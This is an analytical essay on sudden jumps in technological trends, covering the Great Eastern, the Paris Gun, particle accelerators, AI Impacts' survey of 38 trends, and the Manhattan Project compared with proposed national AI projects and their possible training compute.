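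The naval record's growth was speeding up. The figure of 416 years implies growth of only about 0.43 percent a year, roughly the average since 1701. The record grew by 0.8 percent a year between 1804 and 1852, and by 1.5 percent a year between 1839 and 1852. At 0.8 percent, the same calculation puts the Great Eastern about 214 years early, and at 1.5 percent, about 117 years early.

A hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply toward a fixed date, fits the acceleration better than any single exponential. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls along a nearly straight line:

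1 / tonnage³ = c · year + d

Here c and d are constants that AI Impacts fitted to the data. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. On this curve, size doubles each time the number of years left until 1869 falls to an eighth. The Duke of Wellington came 17 years before that date. For a ship 6.1 times as large, the remaining time has to shrink by a factor of 6.1³, or about 230, which leaves less than a month. The curve therefore predicts a ship the size of the Great Eastern in 1869, so Brunel's was 11 years early. Measured by displacement, it was 13 years early.

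On the hyperbolic curve, no ship in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, because the curve reaches every size by 1869. Even a ship a thousand times larger than the Great Eastern would have been 11 years early. Comparing the ship's size with what each curve would have predicted for 1858 is more informative. Starting from the Duke of Wellington, the hyperbola gives about 4,300 tons and the slow exponential about 3,900. The Great Eastern was between five and six times as large as either prediction. The curves therefore hardly differ on how far the ship exceeded expectations, only on when a ship of that size was due.

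Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the discontinuity in passenger ship length at 41 years, because no ship was longer than the Great Eastern until the RMS Oceanic in 1899. This figure measures how long the record stood rather than years of earlier progress, but it works well as a check on the forecasts. The exponential trend implied a wait of some four centuries for a longer ship, and the hyperbola implied 11 years. Both were badly wrong, even though the hyperbola had fitted two centuries of data. AI Impacts does not know why ship sizes ever followed a hyperbola.

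The Great Eastern fits the growth trend of Brunel's own earlier ships. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists his Great Western of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons, the Great Britain of 1845 at 3,270 and the Great Eastern at 18,915. The first two imply growth of 13.6 percent a year. At that rate, the third should have followed the second by just under 14 years, and it was finished in 1859, 14 years later. Two ships by one designer are very weak evidence of a trend, and the Persia shows that other builders were not keeping up with it. Still, it may be close to how Brunel saw the project.

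| Basis of comparison | Earlier growth | Great Eastern ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy, exponential (AI Impacts) | 0.43% a year | 416 years |
| Royal Navy, 1804–1852 only | 0.8% a year | about 214 years |
| Royal Navy, 1839–1852 only | 1.5% a year | about 117 years |
| Royal Navy, hyperbola (AI Impacts) | accelerating until 1869 | 11 years |
| Brunel's two earlier liners | 13.6% a year | none |
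| Time until a longer ship (Sempere) | not used | 41 years |

When a quantity's growth is speeding up, the size of a discontinuity in years can depend more on the curve chosen for the past trend than on the project. The ratio of the new record to the forecast varies much less with the choice of curve, and reports of a discontinuity should probably give both figures.

### A ship without passengers

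The cost of building and launching the Great Eastern ruined the Eastern Steam Navigation Company before the ship had carried anyone. The first attempt to slide it into the Thames failed in November 1857, and it did not float until nearly three months later. New owners decided to use it on the Atlantic and cut its coal capacity to suit the shorter route, so the original reason for its size no longer applied by its first commercial voyage. In June 1860 it left for New York with 35 paying passengers, though it had room for 4,000. The owners had expected to earn $700,000 from the visit but took in $120,000.

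Some of this was bad luck. A steam explosion killed several of the crew during the trials, and a storm in 1861 tore off both paddle wheels. The ship hit the rock in 1862 just after it had begun to make real profits, and repairs were slow and expensive because no dry dock in the world could hold it. The ship worked well when full. In 1861 it carried over 2,100 soldiers and 473 other passengers to Quebec in a little more than eight days.

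But the Australian route probably could not have filled the Great Eastern. Hatton reports that nearly a million people traveled from Britain to Australia and New Zealand in the three decades after 1853. That is about 33,000 a year, which the ship could have carried in eight full sailings. More than half of the travelers had government help with their fares, and many of those went in sailing ships that officials chartered at prices steamship owners apparently could not match. Far fewer people came back, and outside the wool season there was little cargo for the return journey. Twenty-four shipping lines planned or started steam services to Australia between 1852 and 1875, and 17 of them lasted less than five years.

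The exception was the Great Britain, which made 32 voyages to Australia with about 500 passengers on each outward trip. Its owners had bought it after a shipwreck for less than a sixth of its construction cost, then doubled its sail area. So one of Brunel's ships did succeed on this route, but it was one-sixth the size of the Great Eastern and closer to a sailing ship with an engine than to the coal-powered liner he had in mind.

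Investors had spent nearly $6 million on the Great Eastern's construction. In 1864 four of the company's directors bought it at auction for $125,000 and hired it out to lay telegraph cable in return for shares in the cable companies. Its enormous hold was finally an advantage in this work. In 1866 it laid the first lasting cable across the Atlantic, and it later laid others, including one between Bombay and Aden. Grace has not heard that anyone intended the ship for this work, and she points out that other ships had laid a transatlantic cable in 1858, though that cable lasted only about a month. The later cable was roughly twice as heavy, so the Great Eastern's size made the job easier but was not strictly necessary.

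For decades, owners kept building liners smaller than the Great Eastern. The Great Ocean Liners lists the City of Paris of 1889 at 10,499 gross tons and the Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse of 1897 at 14,349. The RMS Celtic passed the Great Eastern's tonnage in 1901, and the Mauretania of 1907 was 69 percent larger than the Great Eastern. By then engines used far less coal and many more people were crossing the Atlantic.

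This long delay is the best evidence that the capacity to build giant ships had been idle because they were unprofitable. Before 1858, the reason might instead have been that nobody knew such a ship would work. After that, everybody knew and could copy the design, but nobody did for forty years. The size of docks and harbors also held owners back, but ports enlarge their docks when there are enough large ships to use them, so this limit was partly a result of large ships being unprofitable.

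The Royal Navy, meanwhile, adopted iron hulls almost at once. After France launched an armored warship in 1859, Britain answered in 1860 with HMS Warrior, which had an iron hull and was 47 percent larger by tonnage than the biggest naval ship of the year before. AI Impacts counts it as 77 years ahead of the exponential trend. Larger warships soon followed. Armor and heavy guns required a big ship, so the navy, unlike the owners of passenger ships, had a reason to keep building at the new size. Its ships were also far smaller than Brunel's.

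### The Paris Gun and the record it broke

In 1918 German gunners shelled Paris from about 75 miles away. They fired the 106-kilogram shells at a steep angle so that they spent most of their flight in thin air, which hardly slowed them. The shells rose to 42.3 kilometers. This height was only a by-product of the range, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) puts the gun 227 years ahead of the trend for the greatest height reached by a man-made object.

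AI Impacts' publications give conflicting figures for the altitude record that the Paris Gun broke. Grace gives the earlier record as about one mile, set by another German gun. That cannot be right for a series that covers all man-made objects, since AI Impacts reports that a balloon reached 7,280 meters, about four and a half miles, in 1803. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also describes two Englishmen taking a balloon to 7,315 meters in 1862. A mile is implausible even for guns. A shell fired at 45 degrees rises to roughly a quarter of its range, so a peak of one mile would mean a range of only four miles, far too short for a heavy gun of that period.

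The altitude study names the earlier gun as "Max", a 38-centimeter naval weapon from 1914, but gives no height for it. To count as a record, its shells must have gone higher than the balloons. The mile is therefore most likely a mistake, but it does not undermine the figure of 227 years, because AI Impacts calculated that from a series that includes the balloons.

More seriously, the series may be missing some balloons. Weather services had begun to send up small uncrewed ones, about six feet across, with instruments that came down by parachute. In September 1914 a New Zealand newspaper, the King Country Chronicle, reported in *Twenty-Three Miles High* (1914) that one had recently climbed to 37,000 meters over Pavia, Italy, and that the previous record was 30,400 meters, set over South Dakota in 1910. AI Impacts mentions neither flight, although it thought its data for this period was probably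 missing little except some military projectiles.

If the Pavia figure is correct, the Paris Gun raised the altitude record by 14 percent. The gun was then about 16 years ahead of a straight-line trend from the 1803 balloon to the Pavia one, and not ahead at all of the much faster trend between 1910 and 1914. A single newspaper story is weak evidence, and instruments of the time measured such heights poorly. But even if only the 1910 flight is genuine, the straight-line figure falls to around 47 years. The Paris Gun was very probably a large jump for artillery. It is much less certain that it was one for altitude in general, where balloons have to be counted, as television masts do when judging the Burj Khalifa.

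Any explanation of why nobody had built such a gun before is partly guesswork. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gunners could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians, so hitting anywhere in the city was enough. Grace suggests that a gun with this range may have been feasible for some time but not worth having, because an ordinary army would not give up so much accuracy and destructive power for distance. This fits the gun's strengths and weaknesses, but Grace offers no evidence on whether the steel, propellant and machining of, say, 1900 were good enough, which one would need to know to confirm the explanation.

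The later history gives the suggestion some support. The record stood for 24 years, until a German V-2 rocket went higher in October 1942. Germany's case is hard to interpret because the Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having such guns. The German army's interest in rockets in the 1930s began partly as a search for a replacement, so some in the army evidently still wanted the range. But the ban did not apply to the victors, and none of them fired anything higher during those years.

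Unused capacity may stay unused because exploiting it does not pay. This explanation is convincing for the ship, because builders had a working example and did not follow it for forty years, but it is only plausible for the gun. It also supports AI Impacts' objection that developers would already be using far more hardware if that were a cheap way to get better AI. When builders leave a large margin unused, the most likely reason is that they expect little from it, and a project that uses it up may set an astonishing record but achieve little else.

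They can be wrong about this, since the Great Eastern's hold turned out to be valuable for a purpose that nobody seems to have planned. Poor value also doesn't guarantee that nobody will use the margin. Brunel overestimated the demand for his ship, and the German army wanted an effect that other armies did not think worth the price. A forecaster who considered only profitable projects would have missed both.

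## Particle accelerators and the survey of 38 trends

Particle accelerators are also huge and expensive, and physicists rarely build a new record-holder, but their records have risen without a jump like the Great Eastern's. An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles, mostly protons or electrons, so that physicists can study what happens when they collide. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a ring nine kilometers across. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) looks at three measures and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them:

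- Particle energy is the energy of motion that the machine gives to each particle.
- Center-of-mass energy is the part of a collision's energy that can go into making new particles, leaving out whatever merely carries the debris forward.
- The Lorentz factor is the factor by which time, length and mass change for a particle at a given speed.

AI Impacts calculated particle energy, center-of-mass energy and Lorentz factor from one chart in a Cornell University course, so the three measures are not independent evidence. When a fast particle hits a stationary one, the center-of-mass energy grows with the square root of the particle energy. The Lorentz factor is the particle's total energy divided by its energy at rest. For a given kind of particle, a machine that is four years ahead of trend on one measure will therefore be about four years ahead on the other two.

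Physicists call such charts Livingston plots, after M. Stanley Livingston, who published the first in 1954. He noted that energy records rose tenfold every six years, according to *Livingston plot*, a guide in the physics magazine Symmetry. The charts compare old and new machines by the energy a particle would need to produce an equally energetic collision with a stationary proton. For the LHC, this energy is nearly 100,000 TeV (trillion electronvolts), although each of its two beams reaches only 6.5 TeV.

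### Three periods of growth

The record looks fairly straight overall on a logarithmic scale, but it consists of three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each began with new designs that allowed rapid progress and flattened as those designs neared their limits. *Accelerators and detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1999) describes the limits and how physicists got past them.

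The earliest machines pushed particles once through a high voltage, which could not take them much above 10 million electronvolts. The cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence developed in Berkeley in the early 1930s, used a lower voltage repeatedly. A magnet bends the particles into a spiral, and they gain energy each time they cross a gap. The voltage has to reverse in time with their laps, which is easy at first because faster particles follow longer paths and each lap takes the same time. Near the speed of light, the laps take longer and the particles fall out of step with the voltage. To solve this, Berkeley turned to a 184-inch cyclotron with voltages so high that the particles would need only a few laps. The machine was used for military work during the war, and in the meantime a better idea made the extreme voltages unnecessary.

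Veksler in the Soviet Union and McMillan in the United States independently discovered phase stability in 1944 and 1945. If the voltage's frequency or the magnetic field changes in the right way, particles that arrive early or late return to step with the voltage. In a synchrotron, which relies on this effect, particles stay on one circle while the field rises, so builders need magnets only along a narrow ring. Around 1950 physicists also discovered strong focusing, in which magnets alternately squeeze and spread the beam but squeeze it overall. A narrower beam needs smaller magnets, which made much higher energies affordable.

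The growth after 1970 came from colliding two beams and from superconducting magnets. A 30 GeV (billion electronvolt) proton hitting a stationary proton gives a center-of-mass energy of less than 8 GeV. Two such protons meeting head-on give 60 GeV, the energy of CERN's first proton collider. Superconducting magnets then produced stronger fields, which can hold more energetic particles in a ring of the same size. The Tevatron near Chicago, the first accelerator based on these magnets, reached 1.8 TeV (1,800 GeV).

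Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, estimate that the equivalent energy of proton machines grew about 33-fold per decade for six decades. They put the total gain from the first devices of 1930 to the LHC at about a trillion-fold. They attribute a factor of a million to higher spending, which rose from a few thousand dollars to a few billion, and another factor of a million to new ideas.

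Physicists therefore could not have built today's machines decades ago. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) puts the price of each GeV of center-of-mass energy, in 2008 Swiss francs, at 60 million for a CERN synchrotron of 1959 and 0.3 million for the LHC. At the 1959 price, a machine with the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV would have cost 840 billion francs.

Such fast growth also makes it hard for any one machine to count as a discontinuity. At a growth rate of 33-fold per decade, an accelerator has to exceed the trend by a factor of 33 to be ten years early. One with six times the forecast equivalent energy, roughly the Great Eastern's margin, would be only five years early. AI Impacts' result is therefore consistent with machines that were five or even twenty times better than expected, and part of the contrast with ships comes from measuring jumps in years.

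### The collider that Congress cancelled

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which the United States was building in Texas in the early 1990s, would have come close to a jump. It was to be a ring 87 kilometers around with a center-of-mass energy of 40 TeV, over 20 times the Tevatron's. Riordan (2016) recounts in *A bridge too far* that the Reagan administration launched the project to restore American leadership in particle physics, and that Congress ended it in October 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent. Riordan thinks the project was more than American particle physicists could manage, and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable.

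By Palmer and Gallardo's estimate, the SSC would have been a decade too early if it had opened on schedule. That is right at the threshold where AI Impacts starts counting jumps in progress. Prestige was part of the reason for the SSC's size, as it was for some record-breaking towers.

The SSC's cancellation in 1993 offers a test of whether a missed project leads to a later jump. Magnets kept improving afterward, which might have made the next record-setting collider unusually powerful. That collider, the LHC, started up in 2008. CERN put it in a 27-kilometer tunnel left over from an earlier collider and planned magnets with nearly twice the field of the Tevatron's. By 2018 it was colliding protons at 13 TeV, about a third of the energy planned for the SSC.

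The LHC was not early, even if we generously credit it with 13 TeV from its first year. Its center-of-mass energy was about seven times the Tevatron's, which is a factor of 52 on a Livingston plot, or 11 years of progress at 33-fold per decade. Palmer and Gallardo date the Tevatron to 1988, 20 years before the LHC, so the LHC was about nine years late. If we instead extend their line from 1930, the LHC was roughly on time, because the Tevatron had been well above that line. Neither calculation shows a jump after the missed project.

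This is a single case, and cancelling one project is quite different from banning a whole field. It seems the technical limit kept rising while governments became less willing to build near it. No other country offered to build a 40 TeV machine.

The waits have since become longer. Shiltsev (2012) already wrote in *High energy particle colliders* that progress with colliding beams had greatly slowed. If the old trend had continued from the LHC's opening, the record-holder in 2026 would reach about 300 TeV. Physicists discussed 60 TeV colliders in the 1990s, and one that opened in 2026 would be about nine years behind the trend.

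### How AI Impacts chose its trends

Accelerators are one of 21 subjects in AI Impacts' survey of technological history, which also produced the figures for towers, ships and the Paris Gun. The researchers collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and a bounty they offered for suggestions in 2015. For each one, they looked for a quantity they could track over time, and they ended up with 38 trends. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, for instance, they tracked the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

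AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because the researchers picked subjects that already looked discontinuous. They followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps outside those periods. Grace says the team found many discontinuities where it had not been looking for any. She had taken the shortage of good suggestions as a sign that jumps were rare, but now thinks it was partly because the search was not very effective.

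Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust discontinuity equal to a century or more of progress. The average trend had about one per thousand years. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's progress, or 38 percent among the trends that had at least one.

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists only ten events that produced large, sudden jumps in technological progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the ship Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

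Discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress soon. The Great Eastern and the Burj Khalifa would be exceptions, since nobody beat either record for a long time.

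The pattern most relevant to large, irregular projects is that trends in the size of some kind of object had over five discontinuities each, compared with about two for the average trend. These figures include jumps that were not robust, and they count some events several times. The Empire State Building, for example, appears in four series of height records. Eleven other discontinuities are increases in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships, all of which disappear if one expects hyperbolic growth.

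The pattern still holds under a stricter count. AI Impacts lists 15 events that produced robust discontinuities of ten years or more. Six of them involve ships, bridges or tall structures, which make up only three of the 21 subjects.

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by how close each measure comes to the technology's purpose. It defines a "feature" as something desirable that is not the main point.

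| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | size of the largest ship | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical feature | light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Performance of a product | cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Other | total books produced | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The size of the largest AI training run is hard to classify in this table. It is a measure of size, like a ship's tonnage, but developers increase it deliberately because they expect better models.

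### Whether steady effort prevents jumps

The pattern in the table may arise because few people push a feature like size to its limit, which leaves room for somebody to go much further. Grace asks whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into them, but AI Impacts had not tested this, and six measures of performance are too few to answer the question.

Accelerators support the idea. Physicists want higher energies because these let them create heavier particles, so energy is close to what they build accelerators for. Panofsky, who directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, observed in 1973 that energies had grown by more than five orders of magnitude while costs had varied by only one or two. The model of spare capacity predicts no discontinuity when projects use a steady share of the limit. Laboratories also filled some of the gaps between new machines by upgrading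 existing ones. According to Panofsky, Fermilab, the Tevatron's laboratory, was working in 1980 to raise the energy of its synchrotron from 500 to 1,000 GeV.

Physicists also had little to gain from jumping to much higher energies. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that discovery depends on the logarithm of the energy, since the masses of the known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth in energy therefore brings only steady progress in physics. A laboratory that raised energy a hundredfold instead of tenfold might pay several times as much for twice the discoveries. Waiting for cheaper technology would often be better.

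But steady effort does not always prevent sudden jumps. Shipping lines had competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing for about eighty years, and their liners gradually got faster. In 1919 the first nonstop flight was around four times as fast as the best liner, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Airplanes had also been improving gradually, but none could make the crossing until it could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were far faster than ships. Accelerators seem to have had no comparable barrier, so a new design could take the record as soon as it was slightly better than the old one.

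### Image recognition and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI. Neither had a substantial discontinuity, but as Grace remarks, "two isn't very many".

AlexNet, a neural network, entered the ImageNet picture-labeling contest in 2012 and mislabeled 16.4 percent of the pictures. Every team in the previous two years had mislabeled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend if one extends the error rate in a straight line, four if one uses its logarithm and six if one uses its reciprocal. Two earlier contests are too few to tell which of these is right, and would hardly have been enough to identify a ten-year jump with any confidence.

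Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on the Elo scale, on which stronger players score higher. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest irregularity was a four-year jump in 2008, when Rybka 3, a strong new program, appeared and the association began using faster computers. Other rating lists that did not change their hardware also rose sharply around then, but by roughly 120 points less, so the faster computers probably account for about that much of the jump.

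The association tests programs on standard home computers, so its ratings leave out exceptionally large machines such as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, home computers running the programs of their day reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, which would put Deep Blue about nine years ahead of them. Deep Blue's exact rating is a guess, and a fair comparison would include earlier machines built specially for chess, so its lead may be smaller. Still, the smooth trend is poor evidence against jumps from very large projects, because it excludes the largest project in the field.

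The same post reports an experiment on hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers are fast enough for a task and lack only the software. The experimenter had Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. Repeating this with less and less time gave an estimate of how well the program would play on older computers. On a home computer from 1997, it would have been about as good as Kasparov. So for roughly a decade, ordinary computers were fast enough for world-class chess, but nobody had written a good enough program. Programmers closed this gap in small steps, so the overhang did not end in a sudden jump.

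In the experiment, the benefit of extra hardware also depended heavily on how many positions Stockfish was already examining per move. Examining about 256 times as many raised its rating by 1,300 points when it started from about 4,300 positions, but by only 500 when it started from about 68,000. These numbers may not apply to other programs. In a similar test, Houdini 3 kept gaining strongly from extra computation at speeds where Stockfish had begun to level off.

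## The Manhattan Project and proposals for a national AI project

Accelerator budgets grew over decades, but the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, lasted only about five years. President Roosevelt tentatively approved it in January 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico in July 1945. Grace puts the cost at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. It was $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, up from a first estimate of about $148 million. In the project's peak year, spending reached 0.4 percent of American GDP.

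Over about a thousand years before the Manhattan Project, the best explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to at most about twice. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming exponential growth. Assuming a linear trend, or excluding the earliest gunpowder, the figure is still more than 3,000 years.

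The jump equaled 7,000 years of earlier progress partly because, as with the pyramids, the earlier trend was nearly flat, growing only about 0.1 percent a year. But the bomb was also more than 2,000 times as powerful for its weight as the best earlier explosive, while the Great Eastern weighed only about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a jump by the same factor as explosives would put it less than six years ahead of its trend.

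### Physics, critical mass and money

Most of the jump came from physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear explosives split atomic nuclei, which involves far stronger forces. A kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules. Hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel listed in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace 2015), holds 142, and uranium in a breeder reactor gives about 80 million. Nothing on the list falls in the wide gap between hydrogen and the weakest nuclear source. Most of the weight of the first nuclear bombs was not fuel. They released only about 0.03 percent as much energy per kilogram as uranium in a breeder reactor, but still far more than any chemical source releases.

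A new source of power does not always bring a jump. Grace points out that the first jet cars to beat ordinary ones were not much faster, although jet cars could eventually go much faster. The first nuclear bombs could likewise have been weak. She thinks critical mass is the main reason they weren't. A nuclear explosion needs enough uranium or plutonium, packed closely enough, for each splitting atom to set off more than one other, and with less than that there is no explosion.

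A reader objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. One made from the impure plutonium of an ordinary reactor would blow itself apart early, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its power per unit weight was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. It also isn't clear that a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945, when the fuel was extremely scarce.

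Even if critical mass did rule out weak bombs, it explains little of the 7,000 years of progress. Grace (2015) observes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. If bombs had improved gradually throughout those years, explosives would still have gained about a thousand years of progress each year. She also warns against confusing this history with another nuclear analogy. A pile of uranium does little until it reaches critical mass, and then reacts very quickly. Some people expect an AI that improves itself to behave like that. Whether or not the comparison is good, it concerns what happens inside one pile, while the jump in explosives came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that change in AI.

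The money mainly determined when the bomb arrived. Grace argues that if countries had spent a tiny sum on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have gone a long time without any and then suddenly had powerful ones. America spent heavily because it was at war and wanted the bomb soon. It tried several ways of enriching uranium at once, which accounted for around half the cost, and other countries later built their bombs much more cheaply. Grace calls her explanations speculative and thinks the timing of the war was probably a coincidence.

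The United States could have spent 0.4 percent of its GDP on explosives in 1930, so in that sense it had plenty of spare capacity, but the money would only have bought a large amount of TNT. In the terms of the earlier model, physicists raised the limit and the government then moved quickly toward it. A much larger training run would have to produce a jump with the same technology, and the bomb is therefore weak evidence that a surge of spending can do that.

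### Why the bomb was no bargain

The jump is much harder to find if one measures explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, production only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

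These numbers are rough. The production cost comes from a story in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission tells an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. The figures for ordinary explosives leave out casings and fuses, so they are too low. AI Impacts has too few earlier prices to calculate a discontinuity and concludes only that the bomb was probably not surprisingly cheap.

Explosive power per dollar is also an imperfect measure of a bomb's value to an air force. An atomic bomb needed only one plane, while a conventional raid needed many, and Grace (2015) notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, compares the bomb with firebombing by cost per death. On that measure, the wartime bombs were about as expensive as firebombing, even with development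 included, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. Even this comparison suggests that the cost advantage took several years to appear.

AI Impacts has a general reason to expect something like this. Large expected gains attract effort, and people keep adding effort until its cost offsets much of the gain. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters per second, and today's guns reached only 100. Manufacturers would then be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but value for money would barely change, because buyers would pay almost a hundred times more for a gun a hundred times as useful.

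Grace describes another version, in which projects get cheaper every year and people start each one as soon as it is worth doing. If a project's cost falls by a tenth each year, then in the first year it is worth doing, it is worth at most about 11 percent more than it costs. A project worth more than that would have been worth starting the year before. Projects worth far more than they cost should therefore be rare, though expensive projects with spectacular results need not be.

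The bomb fits this second version in its outcome but not in its process. Nobody in the 1920s put off building a bomb until the price fell, because nobody thought one was possible. Once physicists thought it was, the government almost immediately judged it worth a noticeable share of GDP. Grace suggests instead that the bomb could have been a bargain, but that the government kept paying for speed until it cost roughly as much as older weapons.

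That is plausible, but the project's budget makes it doubtful that anyone aimed for this result. The project ended up costing about fifteen times the original estimate, although that estimate covered only the years to 1944. If the whole program had stayed within that estimate and produced the same bombs, the bombs would have been remarkably cheap. The rough equality in cost may be partly an accident of the overrun.

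The argument offers limited reassurance about sudden jumps in AI. It implies that a far more capable model would probably be very expensive, so the buyer would not get a bargain. But everyone else would still have to deal with the model's capability, just as the atomic bomb's high cost did not lessen the harm to the people of Hiroshima.

### From a congressional recommendation to the Genesis Mission

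In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in a report that all 12 commissioners voted for. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asks Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies, but does not name a budget. It also recommends that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which government orders suppliers must fill first.

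The proposal looked more like a large procurement program than a new Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

The Genesis Mission, a federal program that has since borrowed the comparison, aims instead to speed up science with AI. President Trump signed the order creating it on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train models for particular sciences and use AI agents to plan and run experiments.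 The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

That last deadline, like much else in the order, was "subject to available appropriations", meaning that Congress had to supply the money. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came as federal agencies were making deep cuts to research grants. By July 2026 the mission had a price tag of $5 billion, with several agencies contributing, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). That is about 4 percent of what the US would spend in a single year today if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

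The department has spread the money widely. In October 2026 it announced new awards that brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The twelve larger, second-phase awards announced that day total $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026), an average of about $13 million each.

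A year after the order, the mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking for money and had been making his case to Congress for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says he also rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

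The Genesis Mission is not an attempt at one record-breaking training run, though it may do a lot for science. It is more like the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s, which the Congressional Research Service contrasts with the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, the government, while energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals and its products had to sell on the open market. Funding for energy research still peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, several times the share that $5 billion represents.

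### How large a national training run could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what a full-scale project could do. They assume that the US government starts the project, brings most of the country's AI computing under one organization, and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the moon program. They neither recommend nor predict such a project.

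They based their budget on NASA's peak spending in the 1960s, about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. This is generous, since the Congressional Research Service puts the Apollo moon program itself at 0.4 percent, the same share as the Manhattan Project and equal to about $122 billion a year today.

The calculation starts from an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, which provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending, with 80 percent going to hardware and chips giving 30 percent more computation per dollar each year:

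0.8 · $244 billion · (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) · 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

A training run then uses all of this for 100 days. The chips do useful work at 40 percent of their full speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations, so the run totals about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. With the smaller budget of $122 billion, it would be half that.

Berg and Ho's other estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. If sales continue on trend and the United States keeps its share of the world's AI computing, the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. A 100-day training run on these would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

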